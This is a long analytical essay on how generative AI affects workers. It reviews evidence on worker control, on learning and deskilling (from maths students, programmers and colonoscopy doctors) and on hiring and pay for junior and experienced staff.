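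HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 316 employees in 42 teams, in which an AI that drew on the firm's own knowledge raised both productivity and satisfaction. Generalists' productivity rose more, and colleagues turned to specialists more often. The trial is one of the few experiments to record satisfaction alongside output, but it compared having the tool with not having it, so it can't show whether choice made any difference.

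### Does skill protect workers?

In Noam Scheiber's reporting, as Doctorow retells it, Amazon programmers said their work had changed from writing code to reviewing the AI's code under time pressure, even though programmers' scarcity ought to make them hard to push around. The e-commerce company Shopify has made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. According to the newsletter AI Central, Shopify also told teams to prove that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire anyone, then quietly softened the policy after a staff backlash.

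Two recent studies help explain why engineers mind. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes engineers who feel they have changed from authors to evaluators, or "prompt monkeys", and who worry about answering for code whose reasoning they can't fully understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who met more problems with AI agents, or found supervising them more demanding, tended to be more concerned about their jobs and less satisfied. The survey can't show whether these difficulties caused the concern and dissatisfaction or the reverse. Developers' enjoyment and sense of ownership hardly varied with either difficulty. One developer wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." So, as Doctorow says, a skilled person can enjoy the tool and still resent the terms on which they have to use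 it.

Skill did make the difference in a sales experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review. A company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, some of whom had a chatbot that did the routine work and filtered out uninterested customers. The remaining customers were harder to deal with. Less skilled agents took longer and reported stress and low morale, while more skilled agents reported more motivation, freedom and satisfaction. They all had the same employer and the same chatbot, so the control claim can't easily explain why only some of them felt freer.

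Forty agents is a small sample, and the result may depend on the tool leaving the hard part of the job to people. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose about equally at every level of seniority.

Radiologists have kept more control than Amazon's programmers, but not obviously because they are more skilled. Insurers insist on their licence, and hospitals can't fill their vacancies. A programmer's skill gives similar protection only while it is scarce. Doctorow told Gizmodo that tech bosses like their staff "terrified" of being replaced by a chatbot. That fear could weaken programmers' bargaining position even if the chatbot couldn't do their job.

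Employers can also find that they have cut too many jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, boasted of using AI to shrink from about 5,500 employees to 3,400. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the chatbot's work was "lower quality" and said the company would hire people for customer service again, which helps customers more than the workers who had already left.

### Bargaining over the machine

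In a passage that Pennisi quotes in a review, Doctorow tells readers to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". His model is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. By his account, the weavers had welcomed many earlier inventions and turned to sabotage only after Parliament refused their petitions to enforce laws that gave their guilds a say over textile machinery. If Parliament had enforced those laws, he argues, Britain might have got the same cheap cloth without the misery. Nobody can test this, and a guild with a veto might also have kept cheap cloth from people who needed it.

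The modern example is the Hollywood screenwriters' strike of 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that writers had accepted word processors without resistance. They think writers responded differently to AI because it threatens to make their expertise less valuable, whereas a word processor saves them time. The workers whom software controls most closely, such as warehouse pickers and piece-rate taskers, are the least able to bargain because they lack the writers' leverage.

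Even a weak form of consultation can help an employer, though. At the medical-device company, headquarters halved the quota based only on complaints, without looking at what employees were typing, and sales went up.

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to change what companies find profitable to build. Their nine proposals include grants for AI that creates new tasks, a tax code that favours automation less, stronger competition policy and a greater voice for workers. They also want to protect workers against the theft of their expertise. The support tool that learned from the best agents' chats shows how easily a firm can pass on what its most skilled people know, and those agents gained almost nothing from the tool.

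Employers can do some of this without new laws. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that firms increasingly buy AI tools from vendors instead of building them, but can still choose how workers use them. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn't just happen. Companies need to act*, the researcher Zana Buçinca suggests asking workers for their own hypothesis before showing them the AI's. That is close to what Doctorow wants for radiologists, but workers with quotas may not have time for it.

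Gans objects that nobody knows what "pro-worker AI" is, including the people who propose it. The comparison of the cleaners' app with Amazon Flex supports this objection, because a government can't easily base a grant or a tax rule on how an employer intends to use software. It could regulate quotas, penalties and notice periods, which are closer to what Doctorow cares about.

The proposals also include looser licensing, which fits poorly with the others. With AI's help, more people might follow nurse practitioners into work that only doctors used to do. But licensing is one of radiologists' main protections against employers persuaded to replace them with AI, so relaxing it would give some workers more control over their work by taking some away from others.

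## Does AI help novices become experts?

AI can help novices learn a subject, but mainly when they ask it for explanations and still do the work themselves. High-school students who could get answers from a chatbot did better on practice problems but worse on a later exam without it. Undergraduates who mostly used one to explain things knew more a week later. The evidence that experienced people lose skills by using AI comes mainly from one study of doctors, and a later trial didn't find the same effect.

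Whether AI helps novices become experts matters to the claim that its gains go mainly to skilled users, because judging an AI's output takes expertise, and people usually gain expertise by doing the kind of task that AI can now do for them. Most studies of AI at work measure output while the AI is available, not what people have learned. To measure learning, researchers have to take the AI away and compare its former users with people who never had it. To measure deskilling, or loss of skill, they have to compare experts' unaided work before and after they started using AI.

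### Lessons the learner can't check

Doctorow writes on Pluralistic that Duolingo's users were furious when its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that AI would replace human language instructors. Learners can spot some errors in AI lessons by looking up a word or noticing that two lessons contradict each other, so Doctorow's claim that they can't is a little too strong. But beginners are the least likely to catch a mistake and the most likely to memorise it.

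Doctorow doesn't object to AI in language teaching. He thinks centaurs could use it to write great lessons, but reverse centaurs can only produce "slop".

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested two kinds of AI help on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to three groups. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, the second also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and the third had a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints but withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

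| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference on the exam.

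The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so students could easily have learned its mistakes, as Doctorow feared. Its errors lowered their practice scores, but the students did little or no worse on exam problems that matched the ones it tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was copying. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and copying a correct answer teaches no more than copying a wrong one. Checking Duolingo's lessons for errors would therefore remove only part of the risk, because the exercises also have to make the learner do the work.

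Students misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better.

The chatbot and the tutor both narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned on the exam. This is a reason to be cautious about the narrower skill gaps in the best-known workplace studies, which mostly tested people while they had AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two studies of adults that found similar results. In one, AI improved people's emails and performance reviews, but they did no better on the next task without it. In the other, consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but lost the ability when they lost the AI, which the researchers compared to an exoskeleton.

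### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 programmers, none of whom had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so most were novices only with Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which was a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. A random half could use an assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

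The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The group without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience, so even experienced programmers did worse with AI when learning something new.

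The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think taught them to debug. Debugging is also the skill they would most need to check an AI's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used it.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
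|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

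The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69% and the other twelve 33%. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group without AI averaged 67%. So the people who used AI in the most thoughtful ways learned about as much as people without AI, and took about as long.

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better at programming. The quiz came right after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would have lasted. Shen and Tamkin expect that an AI agent, which needs less input from its user, would harm learning more than their chat assistant did, but they didn't test one.

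### When an ordinary chatbot helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot and no special safeguards. Each of 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on their computers.

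The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it straight afterwards, from a base of 56.3%. The test had only five questions, so that is about one extra correct answer for every three students. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were hardly better than the other group's, but the essays they wrote a week later without AI were clearer and more relevant to the question.

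It also mattered here how the students used the AI. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work. The first group's higher test scores lasted the week. The second group wrote better essays only while they had the AI.

One likely reason the chatbot helped these students and harmed the Turkish ones is that it took over different tasks. The undergraduates with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and they were tested on their knowledge of the subject. The Turkish students handed over solving maths problems, which their exam tested, much as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers handed over debugging.

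The instructions differed too. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn as they would for a college assignment, and rewarded them for doing well. A junior programmer with a quota works under conditions closer to Shen and Tamkin's. This gives some support to the control claim, because a worker who sets the pace has time to ask why the code works. But neither experiment varied the time pressure, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

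Purpose-built teaching tools have also done well. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a 2023 experiment with fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths. Those given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those given no help by 1.85%. Hints written by human tutors led to slightly smaller gains than ChatGPT's, though the difference could be chance. In both studies the AI was used to teach, and learners had nothing to gain by having it finish the task.

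There is less evidence from ordinary jobs. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seem to have learned from their AI assistant, since they kept some of their gains when it was down. The assistant may have been unusually good for learning, because it showed them the best agents' methods and let them decide whether to follow its suggestions.

Even when AI helps people learn, it may not help novices catch up. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with higher grades and admission-test scores tended to gain more than those at the bottom. This skill amplification in learning would leave weaker students further behind, whether or not students are using the AI.

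### Doctors who may have lost a skill

Doctorow's book repeatedly cites a study of Polish doctors as evidence that AI dulls experts' vigilance. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The study measured their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

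At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without the AI. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, which fits that explanation.

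The comparison has a serious weakness, though. With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI (though this last difference isn't statistically significant). If lost skill were the only cause, the AI would have left the clinics no better off even while it was running. A change in the patients would explain both lower figures, and the patients probably did change. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the busier doctors may have hurried.

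The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They couldn't adjust for how long each doctor spent looking, because the clinics' records didn't include it. Zhou considers this an important gap in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, since less time spent looking could mean fewer adenomas found. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest, as the rebound effect alone would produce. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

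Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious about their study than many people who cite it. In reply to letters, they said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in its search.

### A trial that took the AI away again

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Doctors who had performed over 1,000 examinations before the trial were classed as experienced.

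| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Afterwards, they did almost exactly as well as at the start, despite well over a year of practice in between. That result is from after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups of patients, the last of which was older. Without the adjustment, the doctors seemed to have kept about half of their gain. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly.

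The trial can't rule out a modest effect. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the adjusted odds of finding a growth could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% lower than at the start to 34% higher. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the two trials tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover when it is gone. Their underlying skill would then be intact, but patients examined on a day when the system is down would still get a less careful examination.

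Training with AI might even improve doctors' later performance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study is weak evidence because it included only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

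van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, argue that some loss may be a sensible trade. If an AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend more attention on reaching hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. People made a similar trade when they stopped doing long division. But the doctor still needs enough of the old skill to notice when the machine is wrong, so these doctors want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off.

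### Where the next experts come from

Doctorow and Zuckerman's version of the skill claim is about people who already have expertise, and most of today's experts gained theirs before they had AI. If novices who use AI don't acquire discernment, the claim may become truer over time but apply to fewer people, because fewer will be able to check an AI's work.

The earlier gain formula shows why novices might not bother to learn. In that example, the AI was wrong on 20% of tasks and the novice noticed 40% of its errors. Suppose practice raises that 40% to 70% and nothing else changes.

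| Cost of a missed error (minutes) | Novice's gain when noticing 40% | Novice's gain when noticing 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 135.6 | 133.8 |
| 1,500 | −37.2 | 47.4 |

Novices gain nothing from learning to spot mistakes that do little harm, and even lose a little, because fixing an error takes longer than living with it. When mistakes are serious, the same learning turns a loss into a gain. Novices usually start on work where mistakes do little harm. AI helps them most there, but they also have the least reason to learn what they will need later, and their employers have little immediate reason to teach them.

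In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most junior programmers said that learning with AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of the 13 interviews, the junior no longer had to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, the project's conventions and the design of the whole system. Having fewer small questions is partly a relief to everyone, but it also means that juniors hear fewer of their seniors' reasons.

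Other programmers are more positive. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, in which 36.9% described using AI to do work they could not do before. Some said they had learned new skills. These are the developers' own impressions and may be wrong, as the Turkish students' impressions of their learning were. Choudhuri also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to keep improving their own judgement.

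Some people deliberately keep doing part of the work themselves. In *Guarding against reverse centaurs*, a developer who blogs as myndrws worries about losing hard-won skills and becoming the person who takes the blame for the AI's mistakes. The developer now draws a diagram of a system before letting the AI work on it, asks it to criticise a solution instead of providing one, and often doesn't let it edit the code directly. These habits resemble the ones that were associated with good quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

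Using AI in ways that build skill also takes time, so the claim about skill again depends on how much control workers have. A self-employed programmer can decide to spend that time, but one whose quota is based on AI writing most of the code may have to choose between learning and meeting the quota. Novices have the most to learn and usually the least say over their deadlines, and they may also have fewer junior jobs to learn in.

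## Do the gains reach workers' jobs and pay, and whose?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, though this is still disputed. Experienced workers in those occupations have mostly kept their jobs, but their pay hasn't yet clearly risen faster than other people's. In Denmark, workers who use chatbots earn no more on average than similar workers who don't.

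### Who keeps the gain

A worker who produces more isn't necessarily better off. Suppose a firm's workers each make ten units a day and earn $240, so labour costs $24 a unit. If AI raises each worker's output to 12.5 units and pay stays the same, the labour cost falls to $19.20 a unit. The employer could keep the $4.80 as profit, cut prices, or raise wages to $300 a day, which would bring the labour cost back to $24 a unit.

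An employer with many rivals usually has to cut its prices sooner or later. Workers get a share of the gains if they are hard to replace or could easily find another job.

Whether the firm keeps all 100 workers depends on how much more its customers buy. It now needs only 80 to make the original 1,000 units. If a lower price raises sales to 1,100 units, it needs 88, and if sales reach 1,250, it needs all 100. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that cheaper output can raise employment when customers respond by buying much more of the same thing or of something else. American radiologists have kept their jobs partly because faster reading led to more scans.

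### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could take on, as rated by GPT-4. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer-support study in which new agents gained most.

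From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than if their employment had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, so there is no sign of economy-wide job losses.

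The 13% gap that many articles quote comes from the first version of the paper, in August 2025, and adjusts for shocks to each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later found that such estimates were sensitive to how they processed the data, and they now lead with the simpler comparison. By that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in less than a year.

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure.

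How people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its chatbot or work on them with it. In occupations where people mostly handed over tasks, young workers' employment fell. One standard deviation more of this kind of use went with about 10% lower employment for 22- to 25-year-olds, but with no clear difference for workers over 30. Where people mostly worked with the AI, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster.

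Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up from practice. Discernment is largely tacit, so this would support the skill claim. But they measured both kinds of knowledge crudely, from the education, training and experience each occupation requires. The link between codified knowledge and slower hiring is also no longer statistically significant once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

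### Interest rates, over-hiring and schooling

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. At about the same time, technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Either change could have hurt young people most, because they depend on new openings to get a job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates levelled off and began to fall. But their measure of sensitivity uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office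 jobs.

The table shows how much adjusting for possible causes shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths. The two columns use different sets of firms, depending on how far back their records go.

| Adjusted for | Gap at ages 22–25, firms with records since 2018 (percentage points) | Gap at ages 22–25, firms with records since 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
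| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Education is the only adjustment that makes a large difference to the gap. After adjusting for it, the remaining gap could be due to chance in one set of firms and is only weakly significant in the other. The pandemic may have disrupted the schooling of people who graduated afterwards, which would hurt graduate jobs with or without AI. Or AI may be good at exactly what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree, which suggests that worse schooling isn't the whole explanation.

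Over-hiring explains some of the decline. By mid-2020, young workers in exposed occupations had pulled about 13 percentage points ahead of those in the least exposed ones, compared with 2018–19. They have since fallen back by about 30 points, of which about 13 reverse the pandemic gain and the other 17 put them below their relative position in 2018–19. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the results.

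Timing is a harder problem because other researchers, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, including pay, and any of those differences could have started a decline that AI later added to.

The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024, which explains some, but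 not most, of the difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The 19% figure is best read as a warning about white-collar jobs at larger firms.

### Employers that set out to use AI

An employer may not use AI even in jobs that are exposed to it, meaning that AI could do some of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore looked for firms that were adopting it. They combined LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms with those firms' job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

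Before 2023, junior employment followed the same path at adopting firms and other firms. It then fell at adopting firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment, which had long grown faster at adopting firms, did not change direction. The May 2026 version of the paper keeps this result. "Junior" refers to the level of the position, not the worker's age.

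Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, such as falling sales. The gap was again about 9%. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first AI advertisement. As in the ADP data, the fall came mostly from reduced hiring. Juniors also became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

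These results are compatible with the experiments in which novices gained most from AI. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI takes over some junior tasks and makes juniors faster at the rest. Both changes reduce the number of juniors a firm needs for a given amount of work. Juniors could make up for this by taking on some work that used to need a senior, as Autor hopes they will.

After 2023, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, but more senior tasks don't seem to have moved into those jobs in any measurable way so far. Juniors from mid-ranking universities saw larger declines than those from either the most or the least prestigious ones, so the losses weren't simply largest for the weakest workers.

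The decline in junior hiring began in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that employers held back because they expected AI to do the work soon. Leaving a post unfilled is easier than dismissing someone later. Junior hiring may recover if employers expected too much of AI, but it will probably fall further if they were right. The data don't allow a direct test of this explanation.

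Adopters are larger than other firms, so they might have reacted differently to interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at adopters were more affected by unexpected rate changes. A bigger limitation is that comparing firms can't give a national total, because juniors whom the adopters didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. Adopters account for about 16% of employment in the data. If they also have about 16% of junior jobs, a 9% fall at these firms amounts to about 1.4% of all junior jobs, even if none of the affected juniors found work elsewhere. This is much smaller than the ADP gap, although that gap covers only exposed occupations and later years.

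### What the Danish records show

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 about their use of AI chatbots. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be most useful, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out.

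After two years, users' earnings, hours and hourly wages had changed no differently from non-users'. This was true of daily users, of people who reported large productivity gains, and of each of the 11 occupations. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reached the same conclusion.

The workers did think AI was saving them time. At workplaces that encouraged its use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other parts of their job. If the savings are real, the employer or its customers got most of the benefit. Some may not be real, since programmers in METR's study thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

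Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons why higher output might not raise pay. The effect on pay may depend on whether the worker or the firm brought in the tool. AI might push people out of their more valuable tasks, as it does in Autor and Thompson's model. Workers may also accept the same pay because they like using AI. In that case, Doctorow's centaurs could be better off in ways earnings records don't measure. Job satisfaction was indeed higher among users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots.

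Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, and hiring didn't differ between them either. This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline, because job losses from AI should be largest where people use it.

The American and Danish studies define adoption very differently. Most Danish employers in the 11 occupations had some chatbot initiative, but many had only encouraged staff to use one. Fewer than 4% of the American firms had advertised for someone to build AI into their operations, and those that did were more likely to be redesigning jobs. A firm that hires an engineer to automate its customer service may be more likely to need fewer people than one that buys everyone a chatbot.

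The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. And the comparison can't detect effects that users and non-users share. If AI makes translation cheaper, for example, a translator who has never used it will lose income too.

### Freelancers

Freelance websites can show changes in demand quickly, because clients there hire for one job at a time. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, and rose for AI-related work. Clients also wanted fewer novices for work in which AI assists people.

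A good reputation only partly protects a freelancer against a fall of that size. Suppose clients used to post 100 writing jobs a month and a highly rated writer won ten of them. If clients now post only 60, that writer has to win one job in six, instead of one in ten, to earn as much as before, while competing with other writers who have also lost work. Choosing their own tools also protects freelancers only so far, because they can't control whether clients use AI instead of hiring a writer.

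### Missing jobs and labour's share of income

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, which is consistent with both American studies.

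The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would be if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. A projection over so many years is sensitive to small changes in the assumed growth rate. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, the 1.5 million gap would shrink by around 650,000.

The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Reversing the over-hiring should have brought employment back to the old trend, not 1.5 million below it, unless employers overcorrected. But the calculation does not separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market for office workers.

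Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend, much of it on education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US was set up to help workers adapt to AI, so it has some interest in showing that they need to. That doesn't make the job counts wrong, but it is a reason to judge them separately from the explanation for them.

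Employers give a more positive account. *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, from the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, reports a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiting staff. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These are percentages of employers rather than jobs, so deep cuts at a few large companies could outweigh many small companies each hiring one more person. Companies may also have hired more young people in sales or care work while hiring fewer in office jobs.

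Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits. It can fall while workers earn more. If total pay is 60% of national income and grows by 3% while income grows by 5%, the share falls to about 58.9%. A falling share would be consistent with employers keeping most of AI's gains, but it wouldn't prove that they are. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the share has been declining in advanced economies since the 1980s, long before generative AI. The share also covers the whole economy, including firms that hardly use AI, and doesn't show whether skilled workers or novices are getting less.

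Weak hiring can also hurt people who already have jobs. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, quoted by Irwin and Brown, argues that when employers compete for staff, workers have more options and can demand better pay and conditions. A programmer who can't easily find another job will find it harder to refuse a quota. If AI reduces the number of openings, it could turn some centaurs into reverse centaurs even at firms that haven't changed how they use it.

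### What experienced workers have gained

In the ADP data, experienced people in exposed occupations have only kept up with those in other occupations. They should be pulling ahead if AI's gains went mainly to skilled users. Employment at ages 35 to 49 grew about as fast in exposed occupations as in others. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but starting pay for older new hires rose faster in those jobs. These differences are small, and the data cover only base salaries. Bonuses and shares are largest in the best-paid exposed jobs, so the data could miss some of the gains to senior people.

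In Denmark, the clearest rise in pay was among chatbot users who changed occupation. Users were more likely than non-users to do so, mostly moving into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' did. This fits Autor's idea that AI can help people into work that used to need more expertise. But people often change occupation for better pay, with or without AI, and too few users moved to raise the average for all users.

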